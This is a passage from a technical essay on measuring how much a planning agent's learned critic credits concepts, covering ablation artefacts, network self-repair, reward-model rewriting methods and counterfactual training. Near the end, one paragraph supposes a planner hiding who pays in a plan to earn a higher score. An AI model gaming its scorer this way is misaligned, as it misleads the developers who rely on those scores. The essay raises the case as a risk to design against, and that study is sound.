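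All these tests added a concept. A removal is harder to preserve, because the rest of the state may contain a lot of evidence that the concept belongs there. Suppose ten parts of a plan always occur together, and plans with all ten are as common as plans with none. If an investigator removes one part, the edited state differs from a plan with all ten in one place and from a plan with none in nine, so the easiest repair is to put the missing part back. With half noise, as in Luo and colleagues' settings, and every part on a standard scale, a perfect diffusion model would do this more than 99% of the time. The concept's credit would then be close to 0, and the investigator might conclude that the critic ignores it.

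If plans vary only in eating and paying, the unpaid meal is equally far from both kinds of natural plan. Half the time, a perfect diffusion model would restore the payment, giving a paid meal. The other half, it would remove the meal too, giving an evening at home. Those plans score 6 and 0, an average of 3, so the average credit for payment is 6 − 3 = 3 for all five critics, including the one that ignores payment.

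Luo and colleagues' diffusion model also cannot accept an instruction such as "keep the payment out". They list this lack of conditioning as a limitation, and also note that the model treats each token (a word or piece of a word) separately and covers only one layer. With such an instruction, the model could draw natural states without the concept, but in the restaurant data these would all be evenings at home.

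The choice of diffusion model also matters. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses diffusion models to generate images that activate a chosen feature of a vision network. Replacing a diffusion model trained on a standard image collection with another noticeably reduced the quality of the explanations, and the researchers advise reading each explanation relative to the diffusion model that produced it. Steering the images more strongly toward the feature also made them less like natural images.

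If researchers know what shape the natural states form, they may be able to avoid the repair by making a better edit. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave a small Llama model long lists of random numbers and examined how it represented their average and spread. As the average changed, the internal states followed a curve. Moving a state in a straight line from an average of 300 towards 700 shifted the model's predictions but also made them much more spread out. Moving it along the curve changed the average and kept the spread closer to the intended one. This works because states for averages in between, such as 400 and 500, occur naturally. If a concept is never absent from plans like this one, there is no natural path towards its absence.

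### Aiming the edit at natural states

Grant and colleagues build the correction into the training of the edit. They use distributed alignment search, which learns coordinates for swapping a chosen variable between cases. This method is normally trained only to make the network give the intended answer after the swap. They add a counterfactual latent loss, which penalises edited states that are far from natural states with the same intended content.

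To build a target, they collect natural states that already have all the values the edited state should have, and average them. If ĥ is the edited state and h* is the target, the penalty is

½ ‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h*).

The first term measures the distance between the two states, and the second gets smaller as their directions align. The researchers multiply the penalty by a weight and add it to the usual loss. Training changes only the coordinates used for the swap and leaves the network under study fixed.

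In a seven-billion-parameter language model, giving the penalty a small weight brought the edited states closer to natural ones without reducing the accuracy of the intended answers. In an artificial task with ten classes, training on a version of the penalty alone reduced the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy was 99.9% compared with 99.7%. But Grant and colleagues warn that smaller divergence lowers the risk of hidden pathways without eliminating it. The target is also an average of natural states, which may not be natural itself.

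Unlike a diffusion model without instructions, this method pushes the edit to keep the concept out. If a friend sometimes pays, the target for removing the payment is the average of the meals the friend paid for, and a successful edit would move the critic's score towards 10 and the credit towards −4. However, someone has to label the natural states with the values of every relevant variable.

If every meal has a bill, there are no states of unpaid meals to average, so there is no target. Grant and colleagues also tried a version that compares only the part of the state that carries one variable. That version could take its target for "no payment" from the evenings at home and its target for "eating" from the paid meals. Each part of the edited state would then look natural on its own, but both parts of an unpaid meal already do.

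## Allowing for parts that compensate

An ablation can mislead even if the edited plan is harmless and the replacement is well chosen, because other parts of the system may respond by offsetting some of the loss. Researchers call this compensation, or self-repair when it happens inside a neural network. It can make a concept that matters a lot to a critic look unimportant.

Researchers measure compensation by comparing two effects of removing a part. The direct effect is the change in the output when they hold everything else at its normal value. The total effect is the change when they let everything else respond. If the direct effect is a loss of 5 points and the total effect is a loss of 2, the rest of the system has made up 3 points.

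In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared the total and direct effects of removing a layer from a seven-billion-parameter language model, using 1,209 prompts about facts. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, since later layers would also lose information they needed. When they removed one attention layer, a later attention layer sometimes contributed more to the answer than before. Other late layers had been suppressing the answer and now suppressed it less. At middle depths, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost signal.

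Dropout, which some researchers had suspected of causing networks to develop backup parts, can't explain the effect here, because Google DeepMind trained this model without it. McGrath and colleagues' total also combines more than one kind of compensation. It helps to consider each kind separately, because different measurements reveal them.

### Redundancy

Suppose a critic's score is the larger of two signals, and both are 5. Removing either signal alone leaves the score at 5, while removing both lowers it to 0. The household robot's critic might work this way if it counted either a smile or a word of thanks as proof that the owner was pleased. An investigator who removed the signals one at a time would measure a value of 0 for each, even though the plan's whole score of 5 comes from them.

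If the signals are 5 and 3, removing the stronger one causes a loss of 2, and removing the weaker one causes no loss. The weaker signal is the only reason the first loss is 2 and not 5, even though it looks irrelevant when removed on its own.

The sentences about Mary and John give a real example. In GPT-2 small, three attention heads do much of the copying of the right name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed all three. The model's preference for the right name over the wrong one, measured in logits (the raw scores behind a model's probabilities), fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight heads that earlier researchers had identified as backups roughly tripled their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the three main heads and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

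A rise in the backups' output doesn't prove that they compensated for the missing heads. To test whether they did, Gong and colleagues removed the main heads again but held the backups at their normal outputs. The preference for the right name fell by a further 0.57.

They also prove that a perfectly dormant backup in an intact network can look the same as an irrelevant part, whether a researcher examines its activity, the output's sensitivity to it, or the effect of removing it alone. The difference appears only when the main part is missing. Their method therefore tests the removal of each candidate with the main heads in place and again without them, and ranks the candidates by how much the effect grows. Given one of the eight backups and some other head, it ranked the backup higher 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead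 started by removing other groups of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%. So the method was detecting a response to the loss of the main heads in particular, not just to a disturbance of that size.

### Rescaling

Many networks divide their internal activity by a measure of its overall size. Suppose two parts have activations of 3 and 4. The length of (3, 4) is √(9 + 16) = 5, so dividing by it gives 0.6 and 0.8. If the critic gives each a weight of 5, the parts supply 3 and 4 points and the score is 7. Without the second part, the activations are (3, 0) and the length is 3, so the first part's scaled activation rises to 1 and it supplies 5 points. The score falls by only 2, although the second part had supplied 4.

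Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derive a formula for this. If S is the scale before the removal and S′ the scale after it, then

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × old score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

In the example, this is (5/3 − 1) × 7 + (5/3) × (−4) = −2. The smaller divisor adds about 4.7 points through the first term but also enlarges the loss in the second from 4 to about 6.7, so the net compensation is 2 points.

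Rescaling can even reverse the sign of a credit. If the second part has a weight of 1 and the first still has 5, the original score is 3 + 0.8 = 3.8. Removing the second part raises it to 5, so a part that was adding 0.8 points gets a credit of −1.2. Rushing and Nanda saw something similar in a small language model, where setting a head to zero sometimes raised the score of the right word even though the head had been adding to that score.

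The baseline affects how often the divisor shrinks. For another head in that model, they looked at the 2% of cases in which it contributed most. The divisor shrank in 91% of these cases when the baseline was values from random text, 99% when it was the average, and 100% when it was zero. Across several models, rescaling offset around 30% of a head's direct effect, though they treat this figure as a rough indication.

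In these cases the network does the same division as before on different numbers, and no part of it is compensating for the missing part. Layer normalisation includes a division of this kind, so it could affect the scores of any critic that uses it. An investigator can check for this effect by holding the divisor at its original value during the ablation.

### Counterweights

Suppose one part adds 8 to the score, and a second part responds to the first by subtracting 2, so the score is 6. Removing the first part also stops the second from subtracting, so the score drops by 6, to 0. The direct effect of the first part is 8, because removing it while holding the second at −2 would leave a score of −2. The gap of 2 arises because the second part stops opposing the first, although it looks like repair.

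Rushing and Nanda found neurons that behave like this. When they removed a head just before a small model's last layer, the neuron that compensated most usually did so by pushing less against the right word. Different neurons compensated for different text. Even in the cases with the most compensation, no neuron was among the ten largest compensators more than 16% of the time.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that compensation in general works this way, and that what looks like a response to damage is a fixed opposition that existed before the ablation. They point out that a plain deletion can't test this because it compares only two states. A part that switches on when a signal disappears therefore looks the same as one that always responds in proportion to the signal.

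They therefore varied the signal gradually, using the dose scale on which +1 leaves a neuron's signal intact, 0 puts it halfway between true and false, and −1 inverts it. In each model, the one or two neurons that carry most of the true-or-false verdict form the core. For every true statement and its false partner, the experiment has one intervention inside another:

1. Set the core to a chosen dose on one statement, and to the mirror-image value on the partner.
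2. In this altered model, replace the value of one later part with the value it takes on the partner statement.
3. Record how far the model's preference for the correct verdict falls. This is the later part's contribution, E, at that dose.

Both measurements in the third step come from the altered model, so the damage from changing the core cancels out. E is positive if the later part supports the correct verdict at that dose and negative if it opposes it.

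For most parts, the contribution followed a straight line:

E(dose) = own + gain × dose.

Here "own" is the part's contribution at a dose of 0, when the core carries no signal, and the gain measures how strongly the core's signal reaches the verdict through that part. Ahmad and colleagues call a part with a negative gain a counterweight and one with a positive gain a relay. The counterweight in the calculation above would have an own value of 0 and a gain of −2. It contributes −2 at full dose, 0 at a dose of 0 and +2 at a dose of −1, so its role seems to change although its gain stays the same.

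They chose the later parts from the networks' weights alone, looking for those that promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false". Of the 81 that the core could influence, 68 had a gain reliably different from zero: 52 counterweights and 16 relays. To test the lines, they fitted them at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then ran the experiment at +½ and −½. The median error was 9% of a part's range, and the lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variation at the new doses, depending on the model. The size of a gain correlated with how closely the later part's input weights matched the core's output, which suggests the connection exists before anyone intervenes.

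This is good evidence for a smooth response rather than a sudden switch, but it has limits. The new doses lay between the old ones, so a gentle curve might have fitted as well. The response levels off beyond a dose of −1. The lines also needed separate own values for true and false statements, and without them the predictions for one model were worse than a constant guess. Because the researchers selected parts for their vocabulary, we can't assume that the ratio of 52 to 16 is typical of a whole network. The main experiments cover only one task, with a one-word answer. On the sentences about names, seven of the ten heads in GPT-2 small that the intervention could reach followed the law, all as counterweights.

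A straight line with a negative gain also doesn't show that a part was opposing anything. In the redundancy example, the second signal contributes nothing while the first is 5. If an experimenter lowers the first signal to x, the second contributes 5 − x, which also falls in a straight line as x rises. The untouched models provide better evidence of opposition. In each of the four, the counterweight that Ahmad and colleagues examined most closely already opposed the verdict, contributing between −0.10 and −5.7.

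Rushing and Nanda had concluded that self-repair is too noisy to have a single clear explanation. Compensation for the same head could be near zero on one word and larger than the original effect on the next. Besides rescaling and opposing neurons, they suggest that several layers can do the same job, so that if an early layer fails to do it, a later one detects this and does it. They call this the iterative inference hypothesis and present it as speculative.

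Ahmad and colleagues reply that ordinary ablations give every case a different, uncontrolled dose, which could account for some of the noise. They also found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's 30%. But Ahmad and colleagues inverted a signal instead of removing a part. Inverting a signal need not reduce the overall size of the activity, so there was less for rescaling to offset. Their law describes one kind of compensation well, but it seems too early to call it the only kind.

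### Re-inference

A planning agent can also undo a removal if its world model restores the missing concept from context before the critic scores the plan. Suppose an investigator deletes the drive from the seaside trip, which scored 8, but leaves the parking fee. The critic counts driving as −2, so the edited plan should score 10. If the world model infers the drive from the fee and puts it back, the score stays at 8 and the drive gets a credit of 0 instead of −2.

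If the world model does this nine times in ten, the average score is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 10 = 8.2, and the credit is −0.2. In general, a restoration probability of p multiplies the credit by 1 − p. Conditional resampling shrinks credits in the same way, but in that method the investigator chooses to fill the gap with a likely value. Because the agent here fills the gap without being instructed to, an investigator who meant to ask the swap question gets an answer to the guessing question.

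An agent like the one Byrnes describes, whose thought generator produces only what its world model allows, seems likely to restore a deleted concept before its critic scores the plan. But nobody seems to have tested whether a planning agent does this.

The closest evidence comes from a network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), researchers edited the network's internal representation of the board, for example to change a piece from white to black. The next layer partly undid the edit. They had to repeat it at each layer up to the last, and the predicted moves then changed to fit the edited board. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) explains that the original facts can return from the representations of earlier moves, which the researchers had not edited. The network may be copying the old information instead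 of inferring it, but both processes would weaken the edit.

A similar problem appears in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026). The researchers copied a language model's internal values from a case where the agent or its goal was somewhere else into the original case. Copying one layer never changed the agent's next action in 456 runs, but copying all the layers always did. They conclude that information about the situation is spread across layers. The result would be the same if the model actively restored the original information from context, and this experiment can't distinguish the two explanations.

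Other agents have kept researchers' edits. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) edited concepts in the memory of an agent that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The plan that researchers could read from its memory changed to a worse one, and the agent carried it out. *RolloutFaith* (2026) followed edits through the predictions of two world models, DreamerV3 and DIAMOND. In DreamerV3, most of the effect survived when the researchers reset one part of the model's state, but it disappeared when they reset the recurrent part, which carries information from step to step. In DIAMOND, the newest predicted image carried most of the effect forward.

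These two results show that a world model needn't undo an edit. But the researchers didn't compare a critic's scores, and they didn't delete something that the rest of a plan implied, which is when restoration is most likely. An investigator could look for re-inference by checking whether the deleted concept has reappeared in the representation that the critic receives.

### Interactions, and why removing groups helps only in part

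A researcher who tests a part by swapping values between cases can either remove the part from a normal case or add it to a case that lacks everything relevant. The two tests can give very different results. If a plan's value is the larger of two signals, and both are 5, removing one leaves the value unchanged, but adding one to an empty plan raises the value by 5.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the usual estimate, from removing the part, contains both effects:

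effect of removing = effect of adding + interaction.

For the two signals, removing one from the pair doesn't change the score, while adding one when the other is absent raises it by 5, so the interaction is 0 − 5 = −5. The negative interaction means that the part matters less when the rest of the system is present. For the restaurant critic 6AB, where paying counts only if there is a meal, adding a payment to an evening at home doesn't change the score and removing it from a meal lowers the score by 6, so the interaction is 6 − 0 = +6.

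In GPT-2 small, the head that did most to supply the right name had an effect of 2.575 when added and an interaction of −2.281, so removing it lowered the preference for the right name by only 0.294. Among the model's 144 heads, it ranked first by the effect of adding it and twelfth by the effect of removing it. Adding parts has the opposite weakness. The heads that detect a repeated name had almost no effect when added alone, because the other heads they work through were missing.

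The interaction also depends on how large the edit is. Suppose the score is the product of two quantities, x and y, which are both zero in the comparison case. If both are 1 in the normal case, the interaction is 1, and if both are 2, it is 4. More generally, Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that its size is at most

change in the part × change in everything that bypasses it × greatest curvature of the later computation.

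When they moved one head's value gradually towards its replacement, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved. The interaction disappears if the later computation is additive. An exactly additive critic would therefore create no such interaction between the concepts it reads, but the world model might still create one before the plan reaches the critic.

Closely matched cases make the problem smaller. When two sentences differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, removing and adding gave rankings of GPT-2 small's heads that correlated at 0.996. The correlation was 0.509 on the name task with less similar sentences, and 0.15 in a larger GPT-2 model. But a small edit can miss a real contribution. If both sentences repeat a name, swapping values between them reveals little about the heads that detect the repetition.

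Removing several parts together helps account for redundancy. In another GPT-2 task, choosing a later year, removing one layer reduced performance by 0.374 and removing another reduced it by 0.517. Removing both reduced it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate reductions. White's two rooks were likewise worth more together than their separate removals suggested.

Three parts have three possible pairwise interactions and one that involves all three. A group of n parts has 2ⁿ − n − 1 possible interactions, which is more than a million for 20 parts. Removing the whole group gives only a combined total, so it doesn't show how to divide the credit among the parts. It also leaves out how the group interacts with everything outside it.

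That last omission can be large. Removing the 26 heads that researchers had linked to the name task lowered GPT-2 small's preference for the right name by 4.75, and removing the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44. Removing all 144 lowered it by 3.68, less than removing the 26 alone. The other 118 heads help while the 26 are present, but push towards the wrong name once the 26 are gone. An investigator who judged importance by the size of the drop would conclude that the whole set of heads mattered less than a part of it.

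Even the same backup heads can behave differently from one experiment to another. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the documented backup heads had almost the same effect with or without the main heads. Another switched from hurting the answer by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24 when the main heads were removed. They used different measurements from Gong and colleagues, so the figures can't be compared directly, but treating "backup" as a fixed property of a head would be unwise.

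### Sudden losses in brains

Neuroscientists also study systems by removing parts, and they have found an error in the opposite direction. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) trained rats to press a lever twice, about 0.7 seconds apart. Temporarily silencing part of a rat's motor cortex with a drug made its performance much worse. Yet rats whose motor cortex had been permanently destroyed could still perform the skill when tested 5 to 10 days later. One rat went through both procedures and showed the same contrast.

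They found the same pattern in zebra finches. Silencing a region called Nif turned an adult's song into something like a young bird's babbling, but birds with Nif destroyed sang normally when they started singing again two days later. Nif sends signals to HVC, a region that controls the song's timing. When the researchers destroyed most of Nif on one side while recording from HVC, activity in HVC fell immediately and then recovered. By the second day the song had returned to its earlier form. The birds hadn't needed to relearn it, and a simulation suggested that HVC's neurons could have recovered by adjusting to the weaker input.

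Silencing Nif had therefore disturbed HVC, which could produce the song without Nif once it had adjusted. Otchy and colleagues call a region permissive if a behaviour needs the region's activity but not information from it, and instructive if the behaviour needs that information. A sudden loss can make a permissive region look instructive.

Later work has mostly accepted this distinction but added conditions. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* cites the finch result as a striking example of a deficit caused by an indirect effect. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, a review of work on the auditory cortex, notes that the size of a deficit depends on how long the loss has lasted and is usually greatest early on. In *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences*, researchers used light to disturb Nif's connections to HVC for 200 milliseconds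 at a time while four birds sang, and detected no change in the song. This is compatible with the earlier result, because the drug silenced Nif itself and for much longer, but it shows that the effect depends on the method.

Brains have redundancy too. *Methods matter* describes two regions that can each start a rapid eye movement, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus. Destroying either one in an animal causes only temporary problems, but destroying both causes lasting ones.

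Removing a part from a trained critic is more like silencing a brain region than destroying it, because the critic's weights stay fixed and the other parts have no time to adapt. An ablation can therefore make a part look more important than it is, as well as less. For example, setting a nearly constant quantity to zero can exaggerate its importance.

### What to measure

Each kind of compensation affects the measurements differently, so an investigator needs more than one measurement. This table shows four measurements for each of the examples above. Each figure is the original score minus the edited score, so a negative number means the removal raised the score.

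| Example | Direct effect | Total effect | Sum of the two single removals | Removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of two signals of 5, where the larger counts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| The activation of 4, with rescaling | 4 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| The part worth +8, with its counterweight | 8 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| The drive, which the world model restores | −2 | 0 | 0 | −3 |

The last two columns use total effects. The −3 applies if the world model doesn't add a train once the drive and the parking fee are both gone.

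A gap between the direct and total effects reveals the last three kinds of compensation, but not redundant signals, which show up only when the investigator removes both signals. To measure the total effect in a planning agent, an investigator would edit the plan and let the world model and critic run as usual. To measure the direct effect, the investigator would also hold every other part at the value recorded in the original run. If the two effects differ, holding one suspected part at a time, as Gong and colleagues did with the backup heads, helps to show which part is compensating.

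The direct effect isn't always the right measure, because holding everything else fixed can bring back the problem of off-distribution states. For example, a counterweight may still subtract 2 from the score when the part it offsets no longer adds anything. The total effect includes the rest of the system's response, so it better predicts the score the agent would give after the removal, but it can't show how much the concept contributed before.

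Testing joint removals soon takes many evaluations. A plan with 20 concepts has 190 pairs, so scoring the plan, every single removal and every pair takes 211 evaluations. If the investigator mainly cares about one concept, an approach like Gong and colleagues' needs only 40: the original plan, the 20 single removals, and the 19 pairs that include that concept. A concept whose effect grows a lot once the main one is removed is a likely substitute for it.

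These checks matter most when a credit is close to zero. Before concluding that a critic does not use a concept, an investigator should confirm that the concept's direct effect is also small, and that removing it with its likely substitutes lowers the score no more than removing the substitutes alone.

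## Rewriting the plan, or retraining the critic

An investigator who edits a system's internal state has to find values that fit, then account for the parts that respond to the change. The investigator can avoid this by editing the written plan and having the system process it from the beginning, or by training the critic on edited plans so that they no longer fall outside its training data.

### Rewriting there and back

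Rewriting suits reward models because they score text. Suppose an investigator wants to know how much positive sentiment adds to a score. Comparing the average scores of positive and negative responses can mislead, because if the negative ones also contain more typos, the difference includes any effect of the typos. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a language model to rewrite each response, with an instruction such as to make it negative and change nothing else.

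The rewriter, GPT-4o, doesn't follow instructions exactly. It nearly always corrects typos, whatever the instruction, so the difference in score between the original and the rewrite includes the value of better spelling. The paper's solution is to rewrite the response a second time, back to the attribute's original value, and compare the two rewrites. Side effects that both rewrites share then cancel out.

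Let R(y) be the score of a response y, and let Re(y, w) be a rewrite of y with the attribute present (w = 1) or absent (w = 0). If the original has the attribute, the two possible credits are

single rewrite: R(y) − R(Re(y, 0))

double rewrite: R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)).

If the original lacks the attribute, the double rewrite gives R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)). Reber and colleagues average these credits over many responses.

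To test the method, they took film reviews and added typos only to those that started with a vowel. The first letter should make no difference to a reward model. One review began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr". The first rewrite dropped "It" and fixed the spelling, and the second put "It" back.

| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Many | −7.6 |
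| Rewrite | No | None | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | None | −5.6 |

The single rewrite gives "starts with a vowel" a value of −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0. The double rewrite gives it −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0, which is the sensible answer.

For a review that starts with a consonant, the rewrite is the version with the vowel, so correcting typos would raise the single-rewrite credit instead of lowering it. These errors would cancel in the average if both groups had equally many typos, but here only one group has them, and real data can easily be lopsided in the same way.

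In one of the ordinary samples that Reber and colleagues also print, a chatbot had asked a user to clarify what "task rabbit" meant. Told to make this reply more positive, GPT-4o answered the question instead, and the score rose from 0.077 to 0.108. The second rewrite, meant to be negative, still answered the question and scored 0.094. The measured effect of positive sentiment is 0.031 with one rewrite and 0.014 with two, so more than half of the first figure came from changes that the second rewrite didn't reverse.

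### Tests with known answers

Across all the film reviews, the double rewrite kept the credit for starting with a vowel near zero, however many typos the researchers added. With the single rewrite and the plain comparison of averages, the credit fell further below zero as the typos increased.

In a second test, they treated a sentiment classifier as a reward model and measured the effect of a review's length, which should be close to zero. They then changed the mix of reviews until every long one was positive and every short one negative. Comparing averages now showed a large effect of length. The estimates from both rewriting methods stayed near zero, so the second rewrite made much less difference here than it did with the typos. The single-rewrite estimate did become slightly more negative as the correlation grew.

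A third test measured how much helpfulness affects a real reward model's scores. The true effect was unknown, but it shouldn't change when the researchers make helpful responses more likely to be complex. As they did so, the estimate from comparing averages rose steadily, while the estimates from both rewriting methods stayed nearly level, with the double rewrite changing less.

Reber and colleagues then applied the double rewrite to several leading reward models, which have a reputation for favouring long answers. They found a much smaller effect of length than the comparison of averages had shown, and they suggest that "length bias" may be mainly an artifact of that simpler method. NCSOFT designed one of the models to correct several biases in an earlier model, including length bias. By the double rewrite, the newer model had improved less than the averages suggested, and it may have started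 to penalise complexity.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) also used the double rewrite and found that models preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time. The two results are compatible, since 50% would mean no preference and the figure measures how often the longer version wins, not by how much. But the paper's sample of a lengthened answer changes more than length. The short version lists three benefits of exercise, while the long one adds jogging, cycling, 30 minutes a day and the stress hormone cortisol, all in heavier language. A model may prefer the long version for its extra detail, or reject it for its prose, rather than for its length.

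### When side effects don't cancel

Reber and colleagues prove that the double rewrite gives the right answer on average under two assumptions:

1. The side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite.
2. The side effects add to the score without interacting with the attribute, or with anything the rewriter leaves alone.

The score is then the sum of two parts, one from the attribute and the unchanged content and one from the side effects. The side-effect part has the same average in both rewrites, so subtracting one score from the other removes it on average. They present these conditions as enough to show that the method can work, and it may also work when the conditions don't hold.

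The first assumption fails if, say, a rewriter adds a worked example whenever it lengthens an answer and cuts the example whenever it shortens one. Suppose the critic ignores length but gives 2 points for an example. The long rewrite then always scores 2 points more than the short one, so the double rewrite credits length with 2 points instead of 0. Reporting this as the value of length without mentioning the examples would mislead people, even if one argued that "longer" here means "longer by adding an example", in line with Reber and colleagues' statement that the instruction helps define the attribute.

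For the second assumption, suppose a critic gives positive sentiment 4 points in a well-spelled review but only 1 in a review full of typos. Every review in the sample has typos, and the rewriter always fixes them, whether it makes the sentiment positive or negative. The correct credit for these reviews is 1, but the double rewrite gives 4 because it compares two well-spelled versions. The single rewrite is also wrong. If correct spelling adds 2 points to a negative review, the single rewrite gives a positive review's sentiment a credit of 1 − 2 = −1.

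Collecting more reviews wouldn't correct either error. *VoirDire* (Shin and Sala, 2026) analyses a related method that rewrites the inputs to a panel of language-model judges to find out which surface features affect their judgments. One term in the paper's error bound shrinks as the number of rewritten pairs grows, but the term for systematic errors doesn't. Shin and Sala keep only rewrites that pass automatic checks for preserved content, which reduces the systematic errors if the checks are good.

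Another safeguard is to test an explanation in both directions. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, ask a language model why a reward model preferred one response to another. They then add the proposed feature to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and remove it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its score. Only 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's explanations passed both tests. Explainers they trained on the outcomes of such tests reached 38% to 48%.

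Passing both tests is decent evidence against a constant side effect of rewriting. If every rewrite also polishes the plan and so raises its score by 2 points, a worthless feature passes the first test but fails the second, because removing it raises the score by 2. But a feature worth 1 point also fails the second test, because removing it changes the score by −1 + 2 = +1. Many of the reasons that failed could therefore be true but have small effects.

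Rewriting can also produce incoherent text. In one of Reber and colleagues' samples, a reviewer says they were being kind in giving a film "a 2 instead of a 1". The rewriter changed "worst movie" to "best movie" but left the rating unchanged. In another, it turned a neutral question about folding clothes into one asking whether they should be "frustratingly square". The researchers check samples by eye and avoid datasets where the attribute is poorly defined.

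With a planning agent, the investigator would edit the plan's description and have the world model rebuild the state. The critic would receive a state that the system computed in the usual way, with nothing left over from the old plan in its internal layers. But this doesn't solve the restaurant problem. If the rewriter deletes only the payment, the result is still an unpaid meal, which the critic has never scored in training.

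A cleverer rewriter might explain the missing bill by adding a friend who pays, then remove the friend when it restores the payment. This breaks the first assumption. With the values used earlier, 6 for an ordinary meal and 10 for one that a friend pays for, the credit for paying is 6 − 10 = −4. This is a good comparison between paying and being treated, as long as the investigator notices that the rewriter compared those two.

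### Planning again with the concept barred

The agent can also do the rewriting itself. The investigator forbids the concept, asks the planner for its best remaining plan, and measures the loss:

best score of any plan − best score of any plan without the concept.

This answers the replanning question. Suppose an agent is choosing one dessert. Its critic scores cake at 8 and pie at 7, with 0 for no dessert. Without cake, the agent chooses pie, so the loss is 1. The loss changes with the menu even if the critic's score for cake doesn't:

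| Desserts available | Best score | Best score without cake | Loss from barring cake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake (8) and pie (7) | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Cake (8) only | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Cake (8), pie (7) and trifle (9) | 9 | 9 | 0 |

So the loss measures how hard cake is to replace, not how much it adds to a plan. A concept that the critic scores very highly can have a loss of 0 if something else scores slightly higher.

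People do seem to want to know why an action is in a plan rather than left out. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) showed 15 people plans from three settings and collected 168 questions. The most common kind, with 75 questions, was about why an action was included at all. Another 35 were about why the plan used one action instead of a particular other one.

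Their system turns such a question into a constraint, gives the constrained problem to the same planner, and shows the user both plans with their costs. In one example, a robot carries a pallet from shelf 3 to shelf 6 around a ring of shelves. The direct route takes 9 units of time. If the user forbids the step from shelf 4 to shelf 5, the robot can go the other way around in 16, although the planner might save time by giving a second robot part of the job.

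Every plan that satisfies the constraint was also available without it, so the loss can't be negative if the planner finds the best plan both times. A negative loss shows that the first search missed a better plan. Krarup and colleagues point out that planners often return a valid plan rather than the best one, and that users may find a better plan by asking these questions.

Their planners work with named actions, so barring one is easy. A learned world model has no list of named actions, so the investigator would need a way to detect the concept in a plan. The planner would then search for plans the detector misses, and might, for example, plan to have gateau if cake is barred.

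The search also favours plans that the critic overrates. Suppose the pie is stale and worth only 2, but the critic still scores it at 7. The measured loss of 1 correctly predicts that the agent will switch to pie with little change in the critic's score, but the agent would actually lose 6 by switching.

More specific constraints can separate concepts that usually occur together. For the household robot, an investigator could ask for the best plan in which the kitchen is tidy but the owner is not pleased. The world model might generate a plan to tidy the kitchen after the owner has moved out. A high score from the critic would be a useful warning, because the agent could produce the same plan on its own. But the score might not reflect a settled preference, since training may never have covered that case.

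### Training with parts missing

The other remedy is to include incomplete plans in the critic's training. Hase and colleagues proposed this for text classifiers in 2021 and called it Counterfactual Training. They argue that if explanations are to reflect what a model learned from data, the data should include the kind of input the explanations depend on. They put each text into the training batch twice, once whole and once with most of its words removed at random, and gave both versions the same correct answer.

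This lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets. On texts with missing words, accuracy improved by up to 22.9 points, and the method used to remove the words hardly mattered any more. The explanations also changed considerably. In one set of tests, removing the words that seemed most important reduced the classifier's confidence by up to 24 points less than before. Hase and colleagues take this as a sign that the strangeness of the edited texts had strongly influenced the earlier results.

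Training a critic to give incomplete text the same answer as the complete text also determines how it interprets a gap. Suppose the restaurant critic gets a third value for payment, "hidden", and is trained on meals with hidden payments. Every meal in the data includes a payment and is worth 6, so the critic learns to value a meal with a hidden payment at 6. Paying then gets a credit of 0, as it did with conditional resampling.

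The match arises because a critic that minimises its squared error on incomplete plans learns the average value of the plans that fit the visible parts, which is the answer to the guessing question. Retraining does not help an investigator with the swap question, because it gives the critic no information about a meal that nobody pays for.

A planner that can hide parts of a plan might do so to raise the plan's score. If a friend pays for one meal in ten, as in the earlier example, a meal with the payer hidden scores 6.4, while one that the agent pays for scores 6. The planner could gain 0.4 points by hiding who pays. A developer would want to reserve the "hidden" marker for training and measurement, or make the planner fill in every gap before it compares plans.

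Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, found a correction that takes much less computation than retraining. In their main example, a classifier correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan, but predicts "healthy" once the researchers black out irrelevant parts of the image. They leave the classifier unchanged and add a small linear layer to its outputs, trained to make predictions on incomplete inputs match those on complete ones. In tests on medical images, text and tables, this often reduced the bias at least as much as retraining did, which suggests that much of the bias was a general tendency to favour some answers.

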